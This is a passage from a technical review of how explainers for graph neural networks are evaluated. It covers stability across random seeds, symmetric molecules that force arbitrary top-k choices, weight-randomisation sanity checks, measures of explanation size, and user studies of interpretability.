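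They conclude that the explainers hardly capture the real cause of the predictions. That is too strong because, as with GInX-Eval, a retrained GNN can learn to use other evidence even if the explainer was right about the original GNN. The result suggests that the data are redundant, but not that the original GNN treats the different pieces of evidence as interchangeable, which would make its explanations vary between seeds.

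The removal could also reveal the label. If an explainer takes nitro groups out of mutagenic molecules and ordinary ring bonds out of harmless ones, the new GNN might learn to predict the label from what was removed instead of from any remaining evidence.

### Evidence from counterfactual explainers

More direct evidence comes from counterfactual explainers, which search for a small change to the graph that makes the GNN predict a different label. Kosan and colleagues this time set RCExplainer to change the label, and compared the edited graphs from three seeds. The similarities ranged from 0.84 to 1.00, which they describe as favourable stability.

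These values are misleadingly high because they compare whole graphs, including all the edges that neither run touched. RCExplainer usually deletes just one edge. If two runs delete different edges from a molecule with 31 edges, the edited molecules still share 29 of the 31, which gives a similarity of 0.94. On Mutagenicity, two of the three comparisons gave 0.96, so those runs chose the same edge in only about 40% of the molecules. On AIDS, two comparisons gave 0.84, roughly what one would expect if the runs never chose the same edge. (These estimates again ignore variation in graph size.)

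The comparison includes only graphs for which both runs changed the label, so different single deletions often changed the same GNN's prediction for the same molecule. This is better evidence of several equally good answers than the retraining test, because the model stayed the same. However, ten-edge explanations that preserve a label may behave differently from deletions that change one.

The success rates of counterfactual explainers were mostly steady across seeds. CLEAR, which uses a neural network to generate the edited graphs, failed to change the label of 96% of the IMDB-B graphs with every seed. RCExplainer's failure rate on MUTAG varied more (40%, 60% and 55%), but the test set had only about twenty molecules, so the range amounts to four molecules.

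The size of the edits varied more for CLEAR. On IMDB-B, its successful edits changed 219 edges on average with one seed, and 182 and 181 with the others. On AIDS, the averages ranged from 162 to 185 edges, in molecules that start with only 16. Kosan and colleagues' description of the results for size as drastically different applies mainly to CLEAR. RCExplainer's average stayed between 1 and 1.25 edges on every dataset, and CF²'s average on IMDB-B between 8.3 and 9.0.

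### Local minima and starting scores

Kosan and colleagues attribute the differences between seeds to non-convexity, but they do not test this. Comparing the final loss across runs on the same graph would be one test. If the losses differ, some runs either got stuck in a poor local minimum or ended too early, and running the explainer for longer would help to tell which. If the losses are equal but the edges differ, the loss has several equally good solutions.

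Starting scores can also affect the explanation even when the loss has only one minimum. In GNNExplainer, only the two penalties change the scores of irrelevant edges, so the scores of two such edges in the same graph follow the same update rule and differ only in where they start. With small steps of plain gradient descent, the lower score can approach the higher one but never exceed it.

The seed determines which irrelevant edges fill the remaining places in the budget, however long the run lasts. This would produce the pattern of a fixed core with random padding. Optimisers that adapt their step size may sometimes change the order of the irrelevant edges, and few edges in a real graph have no effect at all, but edges with very small effects should behave similarly. Starting every score at the same value would remove this source of variation. The padding would then depend on the tie-breaking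 rule, so it would be reproducible but just as arbitrary.

The same mechanism could produce the flat masks discussed earlier. If the prediction error has little influence on most edges' scores and the run is short, those scores stay close to their random starting values, which then mostly determine the final ranking. Ties between symmetric edges also contribute to seed variation, but apparently only a little.

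Kosan and colleagues suspect that explaining a GNN after training is a cause of instability, and suggest training the GNN and the explainer together. But explaining a GNN after training cannot cause instability on its own, because gradient methods also explain trained GNNs and give the same explanation every time.

### Sampling noise

An explainer that estimates its scores from a random sample can also vary because the sample is small. An ablation in *GRAFT* isolates this effect. The method normally chooses ten example nodes per class by a fixed rule that spreads them out as widely as possible. The ablation chose ten nodes at random instead, repeated this five times and kept the trained GNN fixed.

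The Jaccard similarity of the selected features was 0.19 on Cora, 0.12 on CiteSeer and 0.43 on Wisconsin, a small network of web pages. With the fixed rule, it was 1.00 on all three because nothing random remained. On Cora and CiteSeer, changing the sample altered the explanation more than retraining the GNN did in the main experiment, where the similarities were 0.90 and 0.29. This comparison is rough because the ablation used a simpler method to calculate importance.

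Fidelity was slightly higher with the random samples than with the fixed rule on all three datasets, for example 0.56 against 0.53 on CiteSeer. Here, too, the content of the explanations changed a great deal, but their measured quality changed little.

Sampling noise is easier to test for than the other causes, because it should shrink as the sample grows. Quadrupling the number of independent samples halves the typical error of an average. If the explanations still disagree after a large increase, something else must be responsible. This test would be slow for SubgraphX, which estimates Shapley values from random samples. Kosan and colleagues needed about 26.5 hours to explain 435 molecules with it, or nearly four minutes per molecule, and they did not include it in their seed comparison.

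### Why training one explainer for all graphs often helps

PGExplainer, TAGExplainer and RCExplainer are amortised, meaning they train a network once and then use it to explain every graph. On every dataset except MUTAG, each method's explanations agreed more between seeds than GNNExplainer's did.

GNNExplainer gives each edge its own random starting score, and these scores largely determine how it ranks edges that hardly affect the prediction. PGExplainer scores every edge with one small network, so edges whose end nodes have similar embeddings must get similar scores. Training this network on many graphs also averages out much of the random noise in individual samples. Networks trained with different seeds can therefore learn similar general scoring patterns and agree even on edges that matter little.

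The advantage depends on having enough graphs to learn from. MUTAG has only 188, and both PGExplainer and TAGExplainer had their lowest corrected scores there, below GNNExplainer's. With a small training set, the explainer's network may learn to choose explanations differently under different seeds. Training set size cannot be the only factor, since RCExplainer reached 0.88 on the same dataset. RCExplainer selects edges that remain important when the graph changes. Kosan and colleagues link this to its robustness to such changes, and it may also help across seeds.

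CF² optimises a new mask for every graph, as GNNExplainer does, but it had the highest agreement of all five explainers on Mutagenicity and the second highest on MUTAG. On Proteins and IMDB-B its agreement fell to 0.34 and 0.32, much closer to GNNExplainer's. Optimising a new mask for each graph therefore does not always make an explainer unstable, and details such as the loss, the penalties or the starting scores probably matter as well.

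Amortised explainers can also produce one run that differs from the rest, which an average over seeds can hide. On NCI1, RCExplainer's second and third runs agreed at 0.94, but the first agreed with each of them at only 0.71. Each run trains one network for the whole dataset, so using only the first seed would have given noticeably different explanations from the other two for many of the 4,110 molecules.

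## Does a high stability score show that an explanation is right?

On NCI1, RCExplainer's second and third runs agreed with each other but differed from the first. Someone who saw only the first run could not have known this, which is the strongest reason to measure stability. A single explanation shown without qualification suggests that the answer is settled. That impression is false if a second run on the same model and molecule marks different bonds, even if the first run happened to mark the right ones.

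Disagreement between runs also limits how accurate they can be. Suppose there is one correct explanation $T$ with $k$ edges, and two runs return explanations $E_1$ and $E_2$, also with $k$ edges, that share $r$ of them. Then

$$
|E_1 \cap T| + |E_2 \cap T| \le k + r,
$$

because $T$ has only $k$ edges, and at most $r$ of them can appear in both runs. GNNExplainer's runs on IMDB-B shared about three of their ten edges, so on average they could have contained at most six or seven correct ones. If two runs agree completely, the limit rises to ten, but the number of correct edges can still be anything from ten down to none. Low stability therefore rules out high accuracy, while high stability rules out nothing. (If several explanations are equally correct, the limit doesn't apply, but the reader still needs to know that the others exist.)

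### Rules that always agree with themselves

A program that marks the first ten edges in the data file, whatever the model, has a seed stability of 1. A more realistic example is the frequency rule that *GRAFT* uses as a baseline. For each class, the rule selects the node features with the highest average value among the training nodes. It makes no use of the GNN, so retraining the GNN cannot change the selection, and the preprint gives its Jaccard similarity as 1.00. (Strictly, this requires the same training nodes each time, whereas the seeds in *GRAFT* also change the data split.)

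The frequency rule can also score well on fidelity. On Coauthor-CS, a co-authorship network, keeping only the rule's features gave a fidelity score of 0.924, against 0.903 for GRAFT's features and 0.068 for random ones. These figures come from a single seed. The GNN probably relied on the most common features, so the rule happened to select useful ones. It would have selected the same features even if the GNN had relied on others.

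Planting a shortcut in the data does not expose such a rule either. In another GRAFT experiment, researchers gave the nodes an artificial feature that matched membership of one class 95% of the time, then retrained the GNN. GRAFT ranked this feature among the top three in all 11 combinations of dataset and architecture. But they concede that the frequency rule would also have found it, since the feature was common in that class.

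Deterministic explainers do use the model, but their stability is just as uninformative. Six of the eight explainers that Nerini and colleagues tested involve no chance and scored 1.00 on every task. One of them, Deconvolution, traces the output back through the network and suppresses negative signals on the way. The results for four of the eight on node classification were:

| Explainer | Feature stability | Feature pertinence | Edge stability | Edge pertinence |
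|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Deconvolution | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Saliency | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

Pertinence compares the explainer's deletion order with random orders, which nominally score 0.5. Across all four tasks, Deconvolution's pertinence was 0.56 to 0.63 for features and 0.81 to 1.00 for edges. Ties may have lowered the feature scores somewhat. Still, its feature rankings were little better than random and its edge rankings were very good, although both were perfectly stable. Choosing between Deconvolution and GNNExplainer by stability would have led to much worse feature explanations.

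Fixing the seed gives any randomized explainer a perfect stability score. This is useful when an auditor needs to reproduce the explanation on file, but it hides the other explanations the method could have produced. Averaging many runs is better because it reduces random variation, although it cannot correct an error that occurs in every run.

### Molecules with two interchangeable halves

Some stable explanations contain an arbitrary choice even though the scores behind them are sound. The molecule 1,4-dinitrobenzene is a carbon ring with nitro groups at opposite corners. Swapping the two ends moves every atom onto an atom of the same element and every bond onto a bond. This swap is an automorphism, a relabelling of the nodes that preserves all the edges and features. An orbit is a set of edges that automorphisms can map onto one another. If we leave out hydrogens and bond types, the molecule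 has twelve edges in four orbits: the two carbon–nitrogen bonds, the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds, the four ring bonds that touch a carbon with a nitro group, and the two other ring bonds.

In the preprint *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Tao and Tan (2026) examine what happens when an explainer has to report part of such a graph. Message passing treats the two nitro groups alike, so exchanging them cannot change the GNN's output. A gradient explainer must therefore give every edge in an orbit the same score, apart from rounding errors.

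The software makes the arbitrary choice when it cuts the list to the $k$ highest scores. All four orbits in dinitrobenzene have an even number of edges, so any report with an odd number of edges must include only part of an orbit. If $k$ is three and the carbon–nitrogen bonds score highest, the report contains both of them and one of the four nitrogen–oxygen bonds. Nothing in the model distinguishes that bond from the other three, and common software takes whichever comes first in its edge array.

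In larger molecules, the cut can leave out a whole nitro group. Xu, Tao and Tan found 25 molecules in MUTAG with two interchangeable groups. Integrated Gradients gave both groups the same total score in each molecule, but in six of the 25 its report, limited to ten edges, included only one of them. In all six, swapping the groups in the report did not change the model's output. A chemist who saw only the report might conclude that the model had relied on one group and not the other. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for this 24% rate is wide, from 11.5% to 43.4%.

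GNNExplainer can make the false preference look stronger because its optimisation doesn't necessarily treat the two groups alike. In one molecule, it gave the groups total scores of 3.515 and 1.198, although the model's outputs on the two corresponding subgraphs were identical.

### Why no cut can avoid the choice

The preprint's main theorem concerns three properties that a user might want from a reporting rule $\Phi$:

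- It is single-valued, so it returns one subgraph for each graph.
- It is minimal. The subgraph passes some test based on the model's output, such as preserving the predicted label, and no smaller part of it passes.
- It is neutral, meaning that it respects symmetry. If an automorphism $\sigma$ relabels the graph, the report is relabelled in the same way, so $\Phi(\sigma \cdot G) = \sigma \cdot \Phi(G)$.

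The theorem states that a rule can have all three properties on a graph $G$ if and only if $G$ has a minimal valid explanation that every automorphism leaves unchanged.

The proof is short. An automorphism maps the graph onto itself, so $\sigma \cdot G = G$. For a single-valued, neutral rule, it follows that

$$
\Phi(G) = \Phi(\sigma \cdot G) = \sigma \cdot \Phi(G).
$$

Every automorphism therefore leaves the report unchanged. If the report is also minimal, it is the kind of explanation the theorem requires. Conversely, if such an explanation exists, a rule that returns it has all three properties.

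Suppose a GNN requires only one nitro group to predict "mutagenic", and the only minimal explanations of dinitrobenzene are the left group and the right group. Swapping the molecule's ends turns each explanation into the other, so no rule can satisfy all three conditions. If the GNN requires both groups, the only minimal explanation is the pair, which the swap leaves unchanged, so the conflict does not arise. Whether the conditions conflict therefore depends on the model as well as the molecule.

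Xu, Tao and Tan claim no novelty for the group theory. They also derive a version for fixed budgets, in which a neutral report of exactly $k$ top-scoring edges exists only if whole orbits can fill the $k$ places. Depending on the dataset, between 19.5% and 39.8% of budgets from 1 to 20 fail this condition. The criterion agreed with direct tests on the models in all 21,298 cases. In the preprint, they describe this as a consistency check because the result follows from the mathematics.

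### How often symmetry matters

Of the 4,337 molecules in Mutagenicity, 93.4% have at least one nontrivial automorphism and so could have tied edges. This figure overstates the practical problem, because two interchangeable oxygens on one nitro group are enough to make a molecule count as symmetric, and a tie matters only if the size cutoff keeps some of the tied edges and drops others.

Some of the symmetry arises because the GNN ignores bond types. Chemists usually draw a nitro group with one single and one double nitrogen–oxygen bond, but such a GNN cannot distinguish the two. In MUTAG, an average of 16.2% of a molecule's edges belong to orbits that would split if bond types counted. A GNN that read bond types could distinguish 99.7% of the affected pairs of atoms in MUTAG, but only 13.9% in Mutagenicity. Giving a model more information therefore does not guarantee finer distinctions in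 its explanations.

In the earlier comparison of rules for ties, array order scored 1.0000 on stability and random choice within the orbit scored 0.8005. Array order scored about 0.2 higher because it made the same arbitrary choice every time. In 93.1% of cases, the two rules produced explanations that were equivalent (an automorphism maps one onto the other) and had identical fidelity. The other cases arise because choices from the same orbit are not always equivalent. For example, two nitrogen–oxygen bonds on the same nitrogen form a different pattern from two on different nitrogens.

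The order of rows in an edge list has no chemical meaning and can change. When Xu, Tao and Tan shuffled the rows, up to 10.6% of the reports on symmetric graphs changed, depending on the setting, but none of those on asymmetric graphs did. Evaluators could therefore shuffle the edges before each run so that a deterministic tie-breaking rule no longer raises the stability score.

However, symmetry explains very little of GNNExplainer's variation between seeds. When two of its runs gave different explanations, an automorphism turned one into the other in only 0.4% of cases. This test probably misses pairs that differ both by a switch within an orbit and in some other way, but most of the variation must have other causes.

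### Reporting whole orbits

A user can avoid the arbitrary choice by giving up strict minimality. Xu, Tao and Tan propose averaging the scores within each orbit, then adding whole orbits, from the highest average down, until the report reaches or exceeds the budget. For dinitrobenzene with a budget of three bonds, this procedure might add the two carbon–nitrogen bonds and then all four nitrogen–oxygen bonds. The report would then contain both nitro groups, using six bonds, twice the budget.

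The average overhead is much lower. On MUTAG, reports grew by 0.43 edges per molecule, and finding the orbits took a median of 0.11 milliseconds. Deleting the reported edges lowered the model's output by 5.14, compared with 5.13 for the original reports, as one would expect when the reports are slightly larger.

A reader who sees both nitro groups in a report still can't tell whether the GNN needs both or whether either one is enough. The reader should at least know that the report shows a whole orbit, as the preprint recommends. Showing the two groups as alternatives would be clearer when one is enough. Combining them can also make the explanation invalid if the added edges change the model's prediction.

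Using whole orbits solves only the problem of ties. A rule that ranks edges by how many links their end nodes have also treats symmetric edges alike and gives the same result every time, but it never uses the GNN. To rule out such methods, evaluators have to change the model and check that the explanations change too.

### Changing the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two such tests for image classifiers. Saliency maps explain a prediction by highlighting the pixels it supposedly depended on. One test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The other trains a second network on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorise, and compares its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

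Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed almost the same however many layers had random weights. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces the outlines of objects. These outlines can look like a sensible explanation even though the filter uses no classifier. Guided Backpropagation has no random steps, so rerunning it would not have revealed the problem.

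In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) later disputed how much these tests prove. They point out that an image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a method may correctly highlight the digit for both a trained and a random network and fail the test unfairly. They made new images by placing two photographs side by side, with only one determining the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only that photograph for the trained network but both photographs for a random one, so it passed on these images, as plain gradients did. Yona and Greenfeld agree that explanations must depend on the model, but warn that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

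The same problem can arise with small graphs, where even unrelated explanations overlap by chance. An explainer could then seem insensitive to the weights just because the budget is large.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) also object, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, that a method that outputs pure noise gets an excellent score because its maps always differ. A good method's maps should retain some similarity when only the upper layers are random, since pixels that the lower layers ignore remain irrelevant. They also found that Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. They conclude that the randomization test should not be used to rank methods.

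Results on graphs support the same conclusion. In the node classification benchmark by Nerini and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation had an edge pertinence of 0.84, compared with 0.68 for Saliency, the plain gradient method. Failing the weight test on images is therefore not enough reason to reject a method for graphs.

Researchers still use the test but claim less for it. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) includes it among the measures of fidelity, and the preprint *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls it necessary but not sufficient. Newer explanation methods can also be insensitive to a model's weights. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that when the last three layers of an image classifier were randomised, the pixel rankings from an explainer called SplitLRP stayed almost the same, with a correlation of about 1.00 between the rankings before and after. This does not prove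 that SplitLRP ignores the model altogether, because another similarity measure fell to about 0.5 and the earlier layers were unchanged.

### Applying the test to graph explainers

Nekka and colleagues randomised the weights of their detector of suspicious interactions and report a correlation of 0.272 ± 0.061 between importance scores before and after. They expected some correlation to remain because their explainer is amortised. Its own network keeps the weights it learned from the trained detector, so it still produces a structured ranking. GNNExplainer, by contrast, would optimise a new mask for the random detector. Nekka and colleagues therefore advise comparing such results only between explainers of the same type. Retraining an amortised explainer on the random model would test more directly whether the method depends on the model.

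Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) used Integrated Gradients to examine a poor rainfall forecast during Hurricane Laura in *GNN-VIEW*, a preprint about a tool for inspecting graph-based weather and ocean models. The explanation ranked high-altitude temperature and geopotential (a measure related to the height of pressure levels) as more important than moisture and wind. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that the model may have relied on large-scale circulation patterns instead of the physical causes of rain. Integrated Gradients is deterministic, so running it again would give the same ranking whether the hypothesis was true or false. Changing the moisture and the high-altitude inputs separately, and measuring the effect on the rainfall forecast, would provide evidence.

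Using seed stability and the weight test together can detect both random noise, which passes the weight test but has low stability, and rules that ignore the model, which are perfectly stable but fail the weight test. An evaluator can measure how similar explanations of the trained GNN are across seeds, then how similar they are to explanations of a GNN with random weights, using the same budget for both. If the two values are about equal, the agreement between seeds is no evidence that the explanation reflects what the GNN learned.

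Kosan and colleagues' comparison of GNN architectures gives a rough idea of the result. On Proteins, RCExplainer's similarity fell by more than half when the architecture changed, so much of its agreement between seeds depended on the model. Without that drop, its high stability would have been weak evidence. GNNExplainer's similarity did not fall, but its low stability was already a reason to doubt it. RCExplainer's drop shows only that its explanations depend on the model, and they could still mark the wrong edges.

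## Does a smaller explanation mean one that people understand better?

Evaluators reward small explanations partly to prevent a method from simply reporting the whole graph, which would be useless. Any limit on size would do that, but researchers usually also assume that people understand a small explanation more easily than a large one. Calculations on graphs cannot settle whether that assumption is true, because it is about readers.

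### Four measures of size

Suppose an explainer gives each of the three nitro-group edges in the nine-edge example molecule a score of 0.8 and each of the six ring bonds a score of 0.1. The software reports the three highest-scoring edges. The simplest measure of size is the edge count, which is 3. Sparsity is the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out:

$$
\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{k}{|E|} = 1 - \frac{3}{9} = 0.67.
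$$

Higher sparsity means a smaller explanation, but papers don't use the term consistently. *BAGEL* mentions earlier work that defines "sparsity" as the share of features the explainer selects, so a lower value means a smaller explanation.

*BAGEL* itself uses the word for a third measure, which it takes from the explainer Zorro and which needs no cutoff. The evaluator divides each score by the sum of all the scores, so that the results $p_e$ add up to 1, and calculates their entropy:

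$$
H(p) = -\sum_e p_e \log p_e.
$$

The scores in the example add up to 3, so each nitro edge gets 0.267 and each ring bond 0.033. The entropy is 1.74, the same as for a mask that divides its weight equally among 5.7 edges (since $e^{1.74} = 5.7$). A mask with only the three nitro edges would have an entropy of 1.10. The entropy penalty in GNNExplainer's loss is different because it treats each weight separately. If all nine edges have a weight of 1, that penalty is zero, but $H(p)$ is at its maximum, 2.20.

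The fourth measure is Effective Compactness, which Nerini and colleagues adapted from work on tabular data. It is the number of edges that must be deleted, in the explainer's order, to change the prediction. The pertinence test stops at the same point. The count cannot exceed 100 or the number of relevant edges. Suppose deleting the nitro edges one at a time lowers the probability of "mutagenic" from 0.92 to 0.80, then 0.60, then 0.35. The label changes at the third deletion, so Effective Compactness is 3.

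The measures can disagree even when the reader sees the same three edges. In the second row of this table, the nitro group is in a molecule with 30 edges, and the other 27 edges score 0.1. The third row uses the original molecule but squares every score. Both rows assume that the model's output falls in the same way as before.

| Mask | Edges reported | Sparsity (higher is smaller) | Entropy (lower is smaller) | Effective Compactness (lower is smaller) |
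|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.67 | 1.74 | 3 |
| Same scores, 30-edge molecule | 3 | 0.90 | 2.95 | 3 |
| Original molecule, scores squared | 3 | 0.67 | 1.26 | 3 |

The explanation is more concise in the larger molecule when measured by sparsity, but less concise when measured by entropy. Squaring the scores leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers the entropy by more than a quarter.

The benchmark by Kosan and colleagues contains an example of the first problem. For counterfactual explainers, they define sparsity as the share of the original edges that remain in the edited graph. RCExplainer's single-edge deletions gave a sparsity of 0.91 on AIDS and 0.98 on IMDB-B because the graphs in IMDB-B are larger. CLEAR had a sparsity of 0.66 on AIDS despite making very large edits there. Most of those changes must have been additions, which this definition ignores.

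### What Effective Compactness adds

Effective Compactness has the advantage of depending on the model's predictions. An explainer cannot get a good score by concentrating its mask on three irrelevant edges, because deleting them would not change the prediction.

For the same reason, the score depends partly on the model's confidence. A prediction made with 0.55 confidence may change after one edge is deleted, while one made with 0.99 confidence may change only after many deletions, even if the explainer ranks the edges equally well. Comparisons between explainers are therefore fair only if they use the same predictions, as Nerini and colleagues did when testing their eight explainers.

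The limit on the count can also make a failure look like a success. If a node has only four relevant edges and deleting them in the explainer's order never changes the prediction, even once all four are gone, the score is still 4. A reader would take that for a very compact explanation.

Nerini and colleagues say the measure quantifies the cognitive load of understanding an explanation. In their main text, they say the cap of 100 reflects the limits of comprehension as well as computation, because nobody can meaningfully inspect more than 100 changes. In their guidelines, they say the cap keeps the computation manageable. They don't explain in either place why 90 changes would be comprehensible. On node classification, Integrated Gradients had the best average for edges, at 37 deletions, and GraphMask had the worst, at 61. Few people would want to inspect even 37 edges.

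Effective Compactness is closer to a measure of necessity than of reading effort, because a reader doesn't normally see all the edges that are deleted before the prediction changes. If the software shows the top ten edges, the reader has ten edges to look at whether the prediction changes after 12 deletions or after 60.

The guidelines recommend that explanations of node-level predictions require changes to no more than 10% of the features. With 1,000 features or more, 10% is at least 100, so the cap keeps every explanation within the target. Nerini and colleagues set no general target for edges because the count depends too much on how densely a graph is connected.

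### When the size comes from the cutoff

An evaluator can cut a soft mask to any size. If the budget is three edges, every explainer has an edge count of 3, which reflects the evaluator's choice. Zitnik Lab kept the top 25% of nodes, edges or features for every method it tested. That fixes sparsity at about 0.75 for all of them, whether the explanation has two edges in a small molecule or 50 in a graph with 200 edges.

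*BAGEL* averages its sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the mask instead of relying on one cutoff. This makes the scores less arbitrary, but the explanation still has no definite size. In a nine-edge molecule, the first three cutoffs would each keep less than one edge, so the result would depend on how the software rounds.

A cutoff can even replace an explanation size set by the explainer. SubgraphX returns connected subgraphs, but Kosan and colleagues needed a ranking of edges to compare it with other methods. They took its 20 best subgraphs, gave each edge one point for every subgraph that contained it, and selected the ten highest-scoring edges. These edges can come from several subgraphs and need not be connected, so they can't be used to judge how readable SubgraphX's own explanations are.

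Explanation size is informative about an explainer only if the explainer determines the size. Counterfactual explainers determine it because they stop when the predicted label changes, and so do methods that return a hard mask without a preset budget. For soft masks, entropy at least describes the explainer's output before the cutoff, although rescaling the scores can change the entropy.

### The argument from working memory

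The usual argument for small explanations starts with the limits of memory. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) cites Miller's 1956 argument that people can hold about seven items in working memory at once, as well as research showing that people prefer explanations that are both simple and highly probable. A smaller explanation also takes less time to check. If a chemist needs ten seconds to assess each edge, three edges take half a minute and 30 take five minutes.

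Miller's limit applies to items, and an item can be a whole group of things that a person recognises as a unit, which psychologists call a chunk. The limit therefore does not translate into seven edges. Narayanan and colleagues note, for example, that the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Similarly, a chemist sees the three edges of a nitro group as one item, while someone who has never studied chemistry sees three bonds between four atoms. The same explanation can therefore take one reader more work than another, and an edge count cannot reflect this.

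Software can do some of the grouping for the reader. The library that Nerini and colleagues built also converts masks into sentences. In their example of a rejected loan, three edges become the single phrase "connections to 3 accounts with prior defaults". They did not include these sentences in their evaluation.

### Experiments with rules

Narayanan and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity slow people down, using decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules, instead of graphs. Participants read that a machine-learning system had studied the food preferences of aliens. They saw a situation, the system's rules for one alien and a recommended set of ingredients, and had to check whether the recommendation followed from the rules. A parallel version used medicines. The researchers used aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about food or drugs.

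In one experiment, the rules had two, six or ten lines, and each outcome had two or five terms. In another, the rules introduced one to five new concepts, such as "windy" for "checking the news or coughing". Some versions named each concept, and others repeated its full definition wherever it applied. The third experiment varied how often the same conditions appeared.

Almost every increase in complexity made people slower. The number of lines and the number of new concepts had much larger effects than repeated terms. Participants also seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simpler lines that each defined a concept for the next.

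Lage, Chen and colleagues extended the work to two more tasks in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). In the simulation task, participants predicted the system's recommendation. In the counterfactual task, they decided if a change to the input would affect whether the recommendation was correct. The researchers recorded response time, accuracy and how easy participants found each explanation to use. New concepts again affected performance more than repeated terms, and the trends were consistent across the tasks and both domains.

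People took longer to use longer rule lists in these experiments, which supports part of the argument for conciseness. The experiments also show that length is only one source of difficulty. Two explanations of equal length can differ in how many unfamiliar ideas they contain, and that number affects difficulty more than how often the same terms recur.

Other studies that Lage and colleagues review had mixed results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that longer explanations made it harder for people to accurately predict the output of house-price models. But Kulesza and colleagues found that complete explanations were important for forming an accurate picture of how a recommender system worked, and two other studies found that larger models are sometimes more interpretable. In clinical decision support, Bussone and colleagues found that overly detailed explanations increased trust but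 led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations or none prevented this but reduced trust. The best length may therefore depend on whether the user needs to predict the model, understand it or decide when to overrule it.

These findings may not carry over to graphs, because people read rules line by line but can take in a drawing of a small molecule at a glance. The alien scenarios also deliberately removed prior knowledge to keep the experiment controlled, whereas a chemist relies on that knowledge when reading an explanation of a mutagenicity prediction.

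### Experiments with graph explanations

In *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of a GNN that sorts the research papers in Cora by topic. They presented the task as an evaluation of a graph-based search engine and recruited people who had used Google Scholar. Ten participants remained after they excluded one who gave the same answer to every question.

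Each participant rated ten explanation subgraphs, two for each of five papers. In each pair, one subgraph had high "simulatability", meaning that it was small and reproduced the GNN's output well, and the other had low simulatability. Participants also saw two versions of each explanation with some part removed. In one version, removing the part changed the output a lot for the part's size, which Liu and colleagues call high counterfactual relevance. In the other, it changed the output less. Participants rated on a five-point scale how well the subgraph reproduced the prediction, how important each removed part was, and how far they would accept the subgraph's output in place of the original.

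Participants accepted explanations with high simulatability far more readily than those with low simulatability ($t = -6.4$ for low against high), although some participants accepted both kinds. Among explanations with high simulatability, high counterfactual relevance increased acceptance further, and the interaction between the two properties was highly significant ($p < 0.00001$).

The study provides little evidence about size, because all the explanations were small, connected subgraphs without cycles. Those with high and low simulatability presumably differed mostly in how well they reproduced the output. If so, the result suggests that conciseness alone is not enough, since people often rejected small explanations that did not preserve the prediction.

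The design has two other weaknesses. Participants saw the GNN's output for every graph as a bar chart, so they could judge how well a subgraph reproduced the prediction by comparing two charts, without understanding the subgraph. The 100 ratings per question also came from only ten people. Ratings by the same person are not independent, so a test that treats them as independent will overstate the certainty of the result.

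*Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes a study in which each participant answered 10 of 32 questions about sentences from film reviews. Each question showed a sentence, its sentiment and several explanations drawn as graphs of words, with darker colours for more important features. Participants chose the best explanation or explanations. In the instructions, the suggested best choice for "is more of an ordeal than an amusement" highlights "ordeal", and a worse one highlights plain words such as "more than".

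Those instructions also told participants that a good explanation should be concise. Their choices therefore cannot show whether conciseness helps, since anyone who followed the instructions would favour shorter explanations. Participants also looked for the cause of the sentence's sentiment, which may not be what the GNN used.

Two later studies compare graphs with text. One of them, *GraphXAIN* (2024), presents a method that explains GNN predictions in narrative form. In its user study, machine-learning researchers and practitioners each saw six examples and rated three kinds of explanation for qualities such as understandability, satisfaction and convincingness. Three quarters of the participants were academic researchers, who probably read graphs more easily than most people affected by a GNN's decisions. The ratings also measure only participants' opinions of the explanations. Narayanan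 and colleagues warn that it may be possible to manipulate people's trust separately from a system's accuracy, so people may find an explanation convincing without understanding it correctly.

*GnnXemplar* (2025) describes a survey with five questions. Each question offered two explanations of the same GNN's overall behaviour, a written rule and a set of one or more subgraphs. The survey's designers made the content of the two as similar as possible so that participants would judge only the format.

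None of these four studies varied the size of a graph explanation while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could adapt the earlier designs to do this. They could explain the same prediction with 3, 6 and 12 edges, match the explanations as closely as possible on fidelity, and ask chemists to predict what the GNN would output after a given change to the molecule. The chemists' accuracy and response times would show whether the smaller explanations helped.

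### Connected pieces and familiar ones

Two explanations with the same edge count and sparsity can differ in how many atoms the reader has to consider. Three scattered bonds can involve six atoms, while the three connected edges of the nitro group involve four. Ten scattered edges can involve up to 20 atoms with no obvious relation between them, compared with at most 11 for a connected piece. Yuan and colleagues designed SubgraphX to return connected subgraphs partly because they consider these easier for people to understand.

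Connected explanations can also be hard to read. Liu and colleagues excluded cycles because they can produce circular reasoning in a citation network. For example, Alice is a database researcher because she cited Bob, and Bob is one because he cited Alice. In chemistry, the same rule would exclude carbon rings, which are among the field's most familiar structures.

Kosan and colleagues found that good scores did not always match human judgement. They drew the explanations several explainers gave for a mutagenic molecule with a nitro group on a carbon ring, and regarded the nitro group and ring as the right answer. CF²'s explanation overlapped most with these. RCExplainer's was very compact and did well statistically, but they judged that it would mean nothing to an expert.

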